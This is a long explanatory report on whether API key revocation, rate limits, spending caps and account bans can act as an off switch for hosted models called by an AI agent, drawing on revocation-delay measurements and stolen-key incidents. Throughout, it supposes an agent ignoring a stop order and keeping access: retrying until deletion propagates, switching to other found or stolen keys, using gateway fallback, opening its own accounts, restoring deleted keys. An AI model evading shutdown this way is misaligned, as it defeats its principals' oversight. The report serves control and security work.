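# API account termination and usage enforcement as an off switch for hosted AI models recruited by an AI agent

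## Calling a hosted model, and who can stop the calls

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, which can include running searches, writing files and calling other software. That software can include a hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and does part of the agent's work in response to requests sent over the internet. The company, called the model's provider, may not have developed the model, but it controls access and can refuse requests. Providers use refusals to enforce billing, share out capacity and keep out abusers, but refusals could also work as an off switch for part of what an agent does.

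An off switch is anything that lets someone stop an AI system from acting, whether or not the system cooperates. Cutting an agent's power counts, but telling it to stop does not, because it may carry on. The recruiting agent is the agent that calls a hosted model, and the recruited model is the model it calls. The recruiting agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose instruction to stop it should obey. The principal and the model's provider are usually different parties who know different things. This raises a question from the theory of corrigibility (how to build AI systems that accept correction and shutdown) about whether the provider's off switch can substitute for one the principal controls.

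Take an imaginary consultancy that wants a survey of research on battery recycling. It sets a research agent to work on its own server. The agent's own model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files and run it, so no outside company can switch off the agent itself. For two parts of the job the agent calls outside models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 summarises papers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checks their statistics. The consultancy is the principal here, and Claude and GPT-6 Astra are the recruited models. (Had the consultancy built the agent on a hosted model, that model's provider would hold a switch over the agent as well.)

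### One request, step by step

Suppose the agent needs a summary of one paper. Its program sends Anthropic a request containing the paper's text, an instruction, the name of the model and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to serve and bill. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of addresses and formats through which one program uses another. Anthropic's servers look up the key. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, each key belongs to an organisation, the customer's account, and each request for a model's output runs in a workspace, a subdivision of that account.

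The servers also compare the account's recent use with its limits. If the key or account fails these checks, the agent's program gets a numbered error instead of an answer. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 401 for a revoked or expired key, 403 for a key that lacks permission, and 429 for an account that has exceeded its rate limit or monthly spending cap. The codes in OpenAI's *Error codes* follow much the same pattern.

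If the checks pass, the provider runs the model and sends back text, and the agent's program determines what happens next. The text may be the finished summary, which the program saves, or a structured request for an action, such as searching the consultancy's library for an earlier paper by the same group. Claude cannot carry out that search itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The agent's program runs the search and puts the result into a new request, and the cycle repeats until a reply contains no request for action.

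The interface is also stateless. As Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains the term, the caller keeps the conversation and sends all of it again each time. (A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic hold the conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.)

Claude does nothing for the research agent between requests, so refusing the next request stops Claude's part of the work. But the agent still runs, it still has the summaries it saved, and a nightly job on the consultancy's server keeps downloading new papers. The agent also has the transcript of its exchange with Claude, and it can give that transcript to a different model to continue from the same point. Anthropic's API, for example, accepts conversation history that Claude did not write.

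A recruited model is idle between requests except when the provider has not finished carrying out an earlier instruction. Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, so one request can set off several searches before any reply returns. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer can submit a batch of up to 100,000 requests, each of which waits in a queue until the model has processed it. In OpenAI's background mode, the model keeps working after the connection drops, until it finishes or someone cancels the job, whereas an ordinary request ends when the caller closes the connection. Cancelling a job requires a working key, so a customer who plans to revoke a key would do well to cancel its background jobs first.

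The largest exception is an agent that the provider runs on a schedule. With Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, a customer can have Claude start a session every night, or as often as every minute, with no request from the customer's machines. If the research agent had set up such a schedule to look for new papers, the scans would continue after the consultancy unplugged its server. Only archiving the schedule ends it permanently. Pausing it prevents later scheduled runs, but sessions already under way continue, and someone with access can still start a run by hand.

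### The provider's five controls

A provider can cut off calls in five ways, which differ mainly in how much else they cut off. In the table, Anthropic is cutting off the research agent's use of Claude.

| Control | What the provider does | What stops in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a response | Cuts off a single reply that its filters flag | One summary |
| Rate limit | Refuses requests above a set number, or a set amount of text, in a given time | The excess; the agent reads papers more slowly |
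| Key revocation | Makes one API key invalid | All calls to Claude with that key |
| Account ban | Suspends or closes an account, which disables every key under it | All calls to Claude from the account, including those of the consultancy's other programs |
| Model withdrawal | Stops serving a model to some or all customers | All calls to Claude Opus 5.5 by the customers affected, whatever they use it for |

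Calls to GPT-6 Astra continue in every row because Anthropic cannot stop them. Calls to both recruited models stop only if two companies act or the consultancy takes two separate actions.

Blocking a response barely works as an off switch. The filters are classifiers, programs that check the text as the model produces it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier blocks the text, the caller receives a technically successful response marked "refusal", so a monitor that counts only errors will miss it. Anthropic advises customers to retry the request on another Claude model and will do this automatically for most models if the customer sets it up. The advice is sensible for a customer whose harmless chemistry question tripped a filter, but it also means that a well-built agent can get around a block with little trouble.

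Rate limits do little to stop an agent because they are set so high. The lowest of Anthropic's standard ceilings for Claude Opus 5.5 is 4,000 requests a minute, and an agent that reads papers one after another would never come near it. If it did, Anthropic's software library would by default wait and retry twice before reporting a problem. The monthly spending cap is more effective. Anthropic sets it at $500, $1,000 or $200,000 depending on the customer's tier, and an account that reaches its cap gets no more answers until the first of the next month unless Anthropic raises the limit. A customer can set a lower cap for the whole account or for one workspace. OpenAI has similar limits, and a project that reaches its own cap stops while the customer's other projects continue. A consultancy that gives its agent a separate workspace with a $50 cap therefore has a crude off switch that works even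 if nobody is watching, but the cap limits only how much the agent can buy, and $50 may pay for a lot of unwanted work.

Key revocation is the narrowest control that stops the calls to Claude outright, provided that the agent has only one key.

### Four routes to the same model

Whether the principal can use any of these controls depends on whose account the calls go through.

In the simplest setup, the consultancy opens an account with each provider and gives the agent a key. Both the consultancy and the provider can then revoke access. At Anthropic, the account's administrators can list active keys and deactivate any of them on a web page or through the *Admin API*. A personal key stops working when the administrators remove its owner from the organisation, but a workspace key keeps working, as does a key tied to a service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person.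 The exception is a workspace reserved for Anthropic's coding tool, where each key stops working when its creator's membership ends. So if the employee who set up the research agent leaves, removing that employee's login may not cut off the agent's access.

The consultancy can also give an agent too much access. A personal key that isn't restricted to a single workspace carries all of its owner's permissions. If the owner is an administrator, an agent with that key can change the status of other keys and invite new members, which are powers the consultancy would want to use against the agent. Restricting the key to one workspace avoids this. Short-lived tokens are another safeguard. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes a method in which the customer's own identity system confirms a program's identity and Anthropic then issues a temporary credential. The consultancy could cut off the agent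 by refusing to confirm its identity again, and access would end when the current token expired.

The research agent might open an account itself, with an email address and a means of payment that it controls. The provider can ban this account, but the consultancy can close it only if it has the login, and it may not know that the account exists. If the agent is spending the consultancy's money, the consultancy could cut that off, but the agent could still use any prepaid credit. Anthropic may start new organisations on a tier with lower limits, which it describes as part of its defence against fraud and abuse. This would slow a new account at first, but the limits rise automatically as the account builds a history.

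The agent may instead use someone else's key, perhaps one that a stranger left in public code. The stranger and the provider can then revoke access, but the consultancy cannot. The provider attributes every request to the stranger, and Anthropic's responses include the identifier of the organisation that owns the key. A provider that sees something wrong will therefore look first at the stranger, and an account ban would cut off the stranger's legitimate programs along with the agent. The stranger may notice only a higher bill or unexplained rate-limit errors.

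Resellers and gateways are companies that sit between the customer and the model provider. A gateway accepts requests under a key it issues and passes each one to one of many providers. OpenRouter is one such gateway, and its *Terms of Service* allow it to suspend, revoke or limit a customer's credentials when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, among other reasons. The terms also make customers responsible for nearly all use of their keys, authorised or not. A provider can cut off the gateway's account, but that would affect every customer whose requests go through that account.

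A gateway can also keep calls going after a customer revokes its key with the model provider. A customer may store its own Anthropic key with OpenRouter for the gateway to use. By default, OpenRouter's *BYOK* ("bring your own key") sends requests through OpenRouter's shared capacity if the customer's key fails. So the consultancy could revoke its Anthropic key and see no further use on its Anthropic account while the agent keeps calling Claude on OpenRouter credit. The "Always use for this provider" setting prevents this fallback, but revoking the agent's OpenRouter key is surer. The consultancy can do that if the OpenRouter account is its own.

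Cloud companies also sell access to the same models. Anthropic operates some of these services, including the one on Microsoft's cloud, but Amazon operates Amazon Bedrock, and Google operates one of the two Claude services on its cloud. On those two, the cloud company checks the credentials and serves the model, so it acts as the provider. Revoking a key at Anthropic doesn't affect credentials that Amazon issued, so a consultancy that buys Claude through Amazon has to stop the agent there.

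### How long a stop takes

The time from the start of unwanted use to the last answered request has three parts. Detection delay runs until someone able to stop the use notices it. Decision delay runs from then until the order to stop. Enforcement delay runs from the order until the provider serves the last request. The total is their sum:

T = T(detection) + T(decision) + T(enforcement)

In a hypothetical case, the consultancy's research agent starts sending confidential client files to Claude at 9:00 on a Monday, one request a minute. An employee notices at noon on Wednesday, 51 hours later. A manager takes two hours to decide and revokes the key at 14:00, and the last request goes through at 14:05. By then Claude has processed about 3,185 requests, only five of them after the revocation. Eliminating the provider's enforcement delay would have prevented almost none of the disclosure. The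 same is true whenever people take much longer to notice a problem than the provider takes to cut off access.

Providers follow a similar sequence. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the steps its investigators take against misuse: they detect suspicious activity, investigate it, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. Investigation and attribution are part of the decision delay, and they can take a long time because banning the wrong customer does real damage.

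The consultancy is better placed than any provider to detect that the agent is disobeying, because it knows what it told the agent to do. If it orders the agent to stop on Friday and the agent keeps summarising battery papers over the weekend, Anthropic receives requests that look exactly like Thursday's. They break no rule, so there is no reason for a filter to flag them. The provider then won't detect the problem until the consultancy reports it, and on every route but the first, the consultancy may not know which provider to contact.

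Enforcement delay depends on the control and on the kind of work in progress. A queued batch, a background job or a scheduled session may continue after an order to stop, depending on what the order covers. With two recruited models, the consultancy faces two enforcement delays at once, and the calls end only when the slower provider has served its last request.

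## Deleting a Google API key: how long a revoked key keeps working

Suppose the consultancy's research agent also calls Gemini, Google's family of models, and the consultancy deletes the agent's API key to stop it. In the spring of 2026, the agent could have kept using Gemini for up to 23 minutes after the deletion. Leon (2026) measured this delay for the security company Aikido in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. The test measures enforcement delay cleanly because Leon knew exactly when the key was deleted and kept sending requests until Google refused them all.

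### Ten deleted keys

In each trial, Leon deleted a new API key, then used it to send Google three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid answer. Across ten trials over two days, the last successful request came between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes after deletion, with a median of about 16 minutes. A spot check a few weeks later ruled out a temporary network fault.

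Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79% of requests in one trial and 5% in another. Keys for Google Maps and BigQuery, Google's data service, kept working after deletion in the same way.

Ten trials from one home connection on the US East Coast are a small sample, and 23 minutes may not be the worst case. Leon kept the request rate low to avoid burdening Google's systems, and could not say whether requests sent at a higher rate would have kept succeeding for longer.

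If the customer has Gemini switched on, whoever holds a deleted key can use it to download the customer's uploaded files and conversations that Google has cached, as well as to get new summaries. A consultancy that deletes a key to contain a leak therefore has to wait until the key stops working before its uploaded documents are safe.

### Why some servers still accept the key

Large providers such as Google check API keys on many servers, each with its own copy of the key records, because relying on one central list would slow down requests, and a fault in the list would stop the whole service. Deleting a key changes the main record, and the change reaches the copies at different times. Engineers call this eventual consistency, meaning that the copies differ for a while but eventually match. Until they do, whether a request succeeds depends on which server it reaches, so the same key can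 work, fail and work again within a second.

Leon inferred this from outside Google, and a second experiment showed how much remains unexplained. In each of five trials, Leon deleted a key and sent requests simultaneously from three machines rented in Google's data centres, one each in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. During the first minute of the first trial, Google accepted 82% of the requests from the American machine, 60% from the European one and 32% from the Asian one. Over the whole period before the key stopped working, the median acceptance rate was about 49% for the American and European machines and 22% for the Asian one.

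Leon had expected the opposite, that the deleted key would keep working longer on machines far from the United States. The cause could be how Google stores its copies or how it routes traffic, since a request from Singapore doesn't necessarily go to a server in Singapore. Whatever the cause, how long an agent keeps access depends partly on where it runs.

### What gets through in sixteen minutes

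The number of requests that Google serves after a deletion is the request rate, multiplied by the time until the last success, multiplied by the average share accepted. At four requests a second for 16 minutes, with 49% accepted:

4 × (16 × 60) × 0.49 ≈ 1,900 requests

This figure is rough because it combines two of Aikido's experiments. The 16 minutes come from the ten original trials, and the 49% comes from the regional test. Replacing the 49% with the Asian machine's 22% lowers the figure to about 850, while keeping the 49% and using the slowest trial's 23 minutes raises it to about 2,700.

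Google's other credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion. A newer type of Gemini key worked for about a minute, enough time for at most 240 requests at the same rate. Service account keys stopped working after about five seconds, enough time for at most 20 requests.

These totals assume an agent that keeps trying. If each request reaches a server at random and 49% succeed, an agent that stops at its first refusal gets about one more answer on average. An agent that retries after each refusal needs about two attempts per answer. With retries, the research agent, which reads one paper a minute, could carry on almost normally for a quarter of an hour. How quickly deleting an older Google key stops an agent therefore depends largely on a few lines of error handling in the agent's own program, which is a weakness in an off switch.

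Sixteen minutes is short compared with the two days the consultancy took to notice the disclosure in the earlier example, but it is a long time for an employee who has just deleted the key and is watching the agent send out client files.

### No way to hurry it or confirm it

In the dialog for deleting a key, Google told customers, "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests." The key then disappeared from Google's web console. Customers could not speed up the deletion, and Google did not notify them when it was complete. Testing the key can't confirm that the deletion is complete either, because a refused request shows only that one server has the update.

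A customer's best evidence is a console graph that divides traffic by credential and shows any successful requests made with a deleted key. But Google groups refused requests from all deleted keys under one label, "apikey:UNKNOWN", so the consultancy could not tell whether they came from the agent or from a forgotten program using a key from last year. Leon advises customers to assume deletion takes 30 minutes and to watch the graph throughout.

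According to Google Cloud's *Manage API keys*, a customer can also restore a deleted key within 30 days, and the restoration may take a few minutes to spread. Leon found no such warning about deletion. The option to restore helps anyone who deletes the wrong key, but an agent with permission to manage keys could use it to restore its own key. The consultancy should remove that permission before deleting any keys.

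### Google's reply, and the newer keys

Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". As Leon understood the reply, Google considered the delay a known property of the system, not a security problem. Leon answered that Google already revokes other credentials within seconds or a minute at the same scale. That is good evidence that faster revocation is technically possible, but it doesn't show how much work it would take to rebuild the system behind the older keys. On 22 May 2026, Leon wrote that Google had reopened the report and was treating the delay as a P0 (top-priority) bug.

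There seems to have been no public report of a fix since then. Google has been moving Gemini customers to the newer keys, which it calls authorization keys, but this addresses a different flaw. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* explains that keys companies had put in public web pages, for example to load a map, could also give access to Gemini.

An older, "standard" key identifies only the project to bill. An authorization key acts under a service account, so Google can check what that account may do. In its documentation, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied on 26 June, Google also promises to quickly stop the use of any authorization key that its systems find leaked, but it doesn't specify how quickly.

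Google has been slow to retire its older, standard keys. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) reports that since 28 May AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, has issued only authorization keys. On 19 June, as Google announced, the Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys, which are keys the customer had not limited to particular services. The June documentation also said that the API would refuse all standard keys from September, but Google had removed that deadline by 26 September, according to the change log at Tech Dev Notes. Compatibility may be part of the reason for the delay. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *My account only generates AQ. keys*, a customer complained that other companies' tools rejected the new format, and asked for the old one back.

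A consultancy's older Gemini-only key may therefore still work, and may still take a long time to stop working after it is deleted. Going by Aikido's tests, replacing it with an authorization key before any trouble starts would cut that delay from a quarter of an hour to about a minute.

### Four seconds at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a similar but much shorter delay. In *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, Agavriloae puts it at about four seconds for changes in IAM, the system that controls who may do what in an AWS account. Even that can be enough time for an intruder with broad permissions to undo the customer's attempt to shut them out. AWS has fixed one case, in which a deleted key could still create new credentials, but Agavriloae reports that others remain open. The customer can prevent this by first applying a block set at the organisation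 level, which takes effect at once and which the intruder can't remove, and then deleting the keys.

An agent sending four requests a second can make 16 in four seconds, fewer than any credential Aikido tested at Google allowed. But the number of requests is a poor measure of harm when one of them can change permissions. An agent that can administer the account can do more harm with one request than the research agent can with 1,900, because the research agent's key only lets it request summaries.

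On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which the consultancy might buy Claude, the way to revoke a key depends on its type. According to AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys*, the customer can deactivate a long-term key (which is reversible), reset it so that the old secret no longer works, or delete it permanently. For a short-term key, the customer has to attach a rule to the identity that generated it. The rule can block that identity from using any Bedrock keys or invalidate every session that began before a chosen time.

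The first of these rules is easy to get wrong because Bedrock accepts keys at two separate addresses, each with its own permission, and a rule that denies only one permission leaves the other address open. An employee in a hurry could block one address, see an error, and assume both were blocked.

Deactivating, resetting or deleting a Bedrock key through the API requires ordinary AWS credentials, not just a Bedrock key. An agent that holds only a Bedrock key therefore cannot reactivate it after the consultancy has deactivated it.

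AWS doesn't state in its instructions how long any of these steps takes to work. A few seconds is a fair guess because the rules run through IAM, but Agavriloae's figure is for IAM in general, not Bedrock keys. In *Troubleshoot IAM*, AWS advises customers to verify that a change has spread before relying on it.

### Stopping an agent is not the same as replacing a key

Providers write most of their advice on revocation for customers whose key has leaked but who need to keep their business running. According to Abbi Labs' summary of Google's checklist, the customer creates a new key, moves the application to it, and disables the old key only once the new one works. Google suggests waiting until then to delete the old key, so that service isn't interrupted. This is reasonable after a leak, although the thief keeps access in the meantime.

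If the agent itself is the problem, the consultancy wants to interrupt its access, so it should disable the agent's key first, issue no replacement, and make sure no automatic renewal system gives the agent a new key. Some protections against key theft won't stop the agent. For example, Google lets a customer restrict a key to certain internet addresses, which stops a stranger from using it elsewhere, but the research agent sends its requests from the consultancy's own server, which the restriction allows.

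A customer can also disable the service account behind a credential. In October 2026 the hosting company Railway disclosed a security incident that might have exposed its customers' Google service account keys. According to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026), disabling the account can stop access immediately but interrupts every workload that uses it. If the consultancy's payroll program shares an account with the research agent, someone will hesitate before disabling it, which adds to the decision delay. Giving the agent its own service account lets the consultancy disable it without interrupting payroll.

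Aikido tested only Google's credentials, so its figures can't be used to estimate how long OpenAI or Anthropic takes to act on a revocation. A customer can measure this in advance with Leon's method, by revoking a spare key, continuing to send cheap requests with it, and noting when the last answer arrives. Repeating the test from the region where the agent runs would make the result more useful.

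Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, proposes an open standard under which every leaked key would be disabled or being disabled within sixty seconds of its discovery. Google's newer Gemini keys already nearly meet that limit if we count only the time between deleting a key and the key no longer working, and OpenAI can halt one of its own internal jobs within 35 seconds of an order. But the sixty seconds begin only when someone finds the leak, and thieves have used stolen keys for weeks before anyone revoked them.

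## Stolen API keys that worked for weeks, and the usage limits that did not stop them

In March 2026 someone stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, and used it for about three weeks. METR (2026) later valued the stolen use at about $600,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, this is the commercial price of the credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free, so METR did not lose that money.

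The key was on a cloud server that a METR researcher had set up personally to run agents. A fault left the server's web app open to the internet for several days, and the thief got one of the agents to reveal the key.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing. Its researchers run large evaluations, so heavy use was normal, and they were used to odd rate-limit errors that were often unrelated to it. Its internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users. Because the credits were free, spending had no natural limit, and METR could not set one on that kind of key.

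Eventually METR's staff realised that the rise in use did not come from an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. They immediately revoked the researcher's access, stopped the server and replaced the keys on it. They also told the developer, which METR doesn't name. METR mentions no earlier warning from the developer.

Nearly all of the three weeks therefore passed before the theft was detected. The slowest of Aikido's deleted Google keys kept working for only 23 minutes. METR's developer may revoke keys faster or slower than Google does, but the difference in speed matters little. At the theft's average rate of about $20 a minute, another 23 minutes would have added about $460 to the $600,000.

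### Why a rate limit slows use without ending it

The thief may have hit rate limits during those weeks without METR's researchers seeing it. If so, the limits, which are not designed to stop theft, did not end it.

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with a method called a token bucket. The tokens in the name are permits to make a request, not the pieces of text that models read and write, which are also called tokens. An account's bucket holds a fixed number of permits and refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one permit, and the server refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. If a full bucket holds B permits and gains r permits a second, the most requests the account can make in t seconds is:

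B + r × t

Suppose the bucket holds 60 permits and gains one a second, and a program sends five requests a second. The bucket loses four permits a second, so it is empty after 15 seconds, when the server has answered 75 requests. After that, the server answers one request a second and refuses the other four. The program gets 3,660 answers in the first hour and about 1.8 million in three weeks. The bucket refills at the same rate however long the program keeps exceeding the limit.

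A request over the rate limit returns error 429 ("too many requests"), usually with the number of seconds to wait before trying again. A well-written program waits that long and then continues, so the limit delays the agent only briefly, and its owner may never learn of it.

When an account has reached Anthropic's monthly spending cap, the error is also 429, but the response gives no waiting time and retrying is useless. If the customer has set its own lower spending limit, the error is usually 400. Counting only 429s therefore does not distinguish a brief pause from a complete stop, and it usually misses the customer's own limit.

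Anthropic applies rate limits to the whole organisation, so a thief and the key's owner share one allowance. If the thief uses it up, the server starts refusing the owner's requests too, with a 429 error. A sudden run of these errors is a useful warning to a customer who rarely sees them that someone else may have the key, but METR's researchers saw them all the time.

Customers can set a lower rate limit for one workspace, which helps more than the standard limits do. If the consultancy from the earlier examples limited its research agent to ten requests a minute, the agent could still read its papers, and anyone who stole the key would get ten a minute instead of as many as 4,000. At that rate, the thief could still make 302,400 requests in three weeks.

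### Spending caps and alerts

Once a monthly spending cap is reached, it blocks further use until the next month, so it can shut out a thief for weeks. A cap could have helped three developers in Mexico, whose small company usually spent about $180 a month on AI services, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. On 11 and 12 February 2026, someone used their stolen key to run up a bill of $82,314.44. Google answered that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials, and the developers said it had offered them no reduction.

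A month later Google introduced monthly caps for individual Gemini projects. The announcement, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026), warns that a cap takes effect after about ten minutes and that customers pay for whatever they use in the meantime.

Even with that delay, a cap would have saved the Mexican company nearly all of the money. The thief spent about $29 a minute on average. Had the developers been able to set a cap of $360, twice their usual monthly bill, the thief would have reached it in about 13 minutes. Ten more minutes would have added about $290, for a total of $650, less than 1% of the actual bill. (This assumes that the thief spent at a constant rate, starting from nothing that month.)

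Providers now offer several such controls. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes hard limits from alerts, which send a notification but let requests continue. A monthly limit stops requests only if the customer also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". Google's *Billing* covers the project caps and a prepaid plan, which is now the default for new Gemini customers. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a separate cap that works for four services, including the Gemini API. That cap became generally available in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

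| Control | What it covers | What happens at the limit | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: customer's own spending limit | The whole account or one workspace | Requests fail until the next month or until someone raises the limit | No figure given |
| OpenAI: hard spending limit | The whole account or one project | Requests fail with error 429 | Not at once; spending can go slightly over |
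| Google: project cap in AI Studio | Gemini use in one project | Google blocks further use | After about 10 minutes |
| Google: prepaid balance | All Gemini projects on one billing account | Every key stops working | Usually within minutes; the balance can go below zero |
| Google Cloud: spend cap | One service in one project | Google blocks new requests and finishes those under way | Not at once; no figure given |

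None of these controls applies to a single key. According to Google's documentation, keys have no billing settings of their own, so a customer who wants to cap one agent's spending has to give it a separate project. At Anthropic, the customer has to give the agent a separate workspace, because the default workspace can't have a spending limit.

Google Cloud's cap would have suited METR's situation because it counts use at list price, without subtracting credits. It can therefore stop a thief who is using up free credits, whereas a cap on the money a customer owes would never trigger.

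But the automatic caps are weakest for the largest customers. Anthropic sets no monthly cap for customers on its Custom tier, whose limits it arranges individually, and Google doesn't offer its AI Studio caps to customers who pay by invoice. These customers' normal use is also likely to be heavy enough to hide a theft.

For smaller customers, the provider's own cap can rise automatically. Google's first paid tier has a cap of $250 a month. An account that has paid $100 can move up to a $2,000 cap three days after its first payment, and one that has paid $1,000 can reach a cap of at least $20,000 after 30 days. OpenAI also raises an account's tier automatically as its credit purchases add up, and higher tiers generally have higher rate limits. If the account automatically buys credit when its balance runs low, a thief's spending could help raise the limits. Google lets customers set a monthly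 limit on these automatic purchases, and a customer who relies on the prepaid balance as an off switch needs to set one.

People may also lift a cap to get a product working again after Google Cloud blocks a service. The cap then won't trigger for the rest of the month unless they also raise the amount. Moving the project to a different billing account removes the cap altogether. An employee in a hurry could do either without meaning to leave the agent uncapped.

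Unit 42, the incident-response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that intruders with a privileged developer's account, not just a key, can create new keys, remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts. In some of its cases, charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone discovered and contained the theft. An agent with those permissions could do the same, so the consultancy should not give its research agent billing permissions.

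Alerts are less disruptive than caps, but they only shorten the time it takes to detect misuse, and sometimes not by enough. In June 2026 a family that runs a tyre shop in Brazil faced a Gemini bill of about $14,000 after an attacker misused a key created for Google Maps. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, a member of the family wrote that Google's automated warning came two hours after the attack and the billing data came after ten hours. Two hours is much faster than three weeks, but the attacker had already run up the bill by then.

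Other thefts have cost far more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), a report on the theft of access to language models, puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a single day. At that rate, if a warning goes unread for eight hours overnight, the thief spends about another $33,000.

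### Stolen keys used in attacks

Spending is a poor measure of harm when a thief uses the model to attack someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes three such operations. Anthropic gives each group it investigates a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group.

GTG-50014 consists of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. During break-ins, the group also stole AI API keys from several victims. It used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

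GTG-50029 is a lone French-speaking hacker with a political cause. In the spring of 2026, the hacker attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacker's software rotated the work among the keys so that its requests blended in with the owners' requests. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the hacker got into the internal systems of at least 14.

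GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking actor motivated by money. After breaking into an AI company's testing system, it took the company's API keys for several providers and automatically switched its attacks from its own keys to the stolen ones. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

The GTG-50020 switch is the most worrying of these details for anyone who wants to stop an agent by revoking its key. Suppose the consultancy's research agent found a second Claude key on the server where it works, and its program was set to use any key it found. Revoking the first key would only make the agent change to the second. The consultancy would then see use on its own account fall to zero, as it would if the agent had stopped.

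Rotating among stolen keys also makes the theft harder to notice. Each owner sees only the extra use on its own key, and a busy company could easily mistake a small rise for normal growth. Spending caps are also less effective, because a thief who spreads the work across many accounts may never reach the cap on any of them.

People directed all three operations, and none of the agents was defying a principal who wanted it to stop. But the cases show that software can maintain an agent's access to a hosted model for a month using credentials that neither the agent nor its principal owns. That software works the same way whether or not the principal approves.

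Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so three weeks or a month may not be the usual life of a stolen key. Threat reports are unlikely to include thefts stopped within an hour and can't include thefts that nobody has noticed.

Unlike the key's owner, a provider can look for suspicious patterns in what the caller asks the model to do. A single request to list a database's users could come from an administrator or an intruder, but a hundred requests that list users, collect passwords and copy files are easier to judge. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised key against the customer who owned it, and caught several of these attacks only by examining multiple requests together.

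A provider has to store requests to examine them together. Anthropic is moving towards storing data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly for this purpose. The consultancy's confidential client files could therefore stay on Anthropic's servers for a month. The stored requests also wouldn't expose an agent that had simply ignored an order to stop, because its requests look innocent even together.

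### The provider sees the key's owner

The provider's records attribute a thief's requests to the key's owner, as in the earlier example of a stranger's key. According to Anthropic's report on misuse, this cover is one of the main reasons criminals want stolen keys, along with their resale value and the free computing power.

Banning the account punishes the victim of the theft. In METR's case, a ban could have interrupted its evaluations of that developer's models, although METR had only lost a key. The retail chain that the ShinyHunters affiliates attacked would have welcomed a ban on the account whose key they were using, but the account's owner was also a victim. Revoking the stolen key does less damage than closing the account, although it still stops any of the owner's programs that use the same key.

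The provider could instead stop an account automatically whenever its use rises sharply. One of the Mexican developers proposed on Reddit that providers halt or verify charges once use passes an abnormal threshold. That is a good argument for a company whose monthly bill jumps more than 450-fold in two days, but it works less well for METR, where a sudden rise usually meant a new evaluation.

It would also cut off many innocent customers. Suppose 100 customers increase their use tenfold in one week, and thieves are responsible in five cases. Suspending all 100 accounts would stop the thieves but also cut off 95 customers who may have just launched a product. A provider that contacts each customer first avoids this but adds to its decision delay, and the thief keeps using the key while the provider waits for an answer. A cap that the customer sets in advance avoids both problems, because the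 customer has already decided how much use is too much.

Okta, which sells login and identity software, reports that some providers automatically log affected users out and remove their payment cards. Removing the card limits the bill, and logging the user out ends a stolen login session. But an API key works even when no one is logged in, so the provider may still have to revoke the key separately.

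Providers can also compare the internet addresses that requests come from with those the owner normally uses. Unit 42 lists addresses it has linked to stolen keys, and advises companies to allow access only from their own networks where they can. Address checks work well against a distant outsider but poorly against an agent running inside the owner's network, and they can produce false alarms for customers whose programs often move between rented servers.

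If the consultancy's own agent were using a stranger's key, the calls wouldn't appear on the consultancy's account, so it would have to look for them in its own server's records.

If the consultancy found the key there, it could report the key to the provider without knowing who owned it. The provider could revoke the key because someone other than its owner had it, without settling who was telling the truth about the agent. The owner's programs would stop working until they had a new key, which they would need anyway.

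## Malware that calls a hosted model while it runs

Some malware (software built to damage computers or spy on their users) sends requests to a hosted model from the infected computer and acts on the replies without a person directing it. This malware is much simpler than a recruiting agent because it follows fixed code and its author chose the model in advance, so it can't look for another model if it loses access to the first. If revoking a key fails to stop this malware, it is unlikely to stop an agent that can find another model. The people who release malware also want it to keep running, so only the victim and the provider have a reason to switch it off.

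Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two malware programs that call a hosted model while they run, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. Microsoft (2025) describes SesameOp, which also contacted an AI company's servers but did not use a model.

| Program | Service it contacted | Who found it | What the provider disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's Gemini | Google, early June 2025 | "Assets" linked to the activity; no date given |
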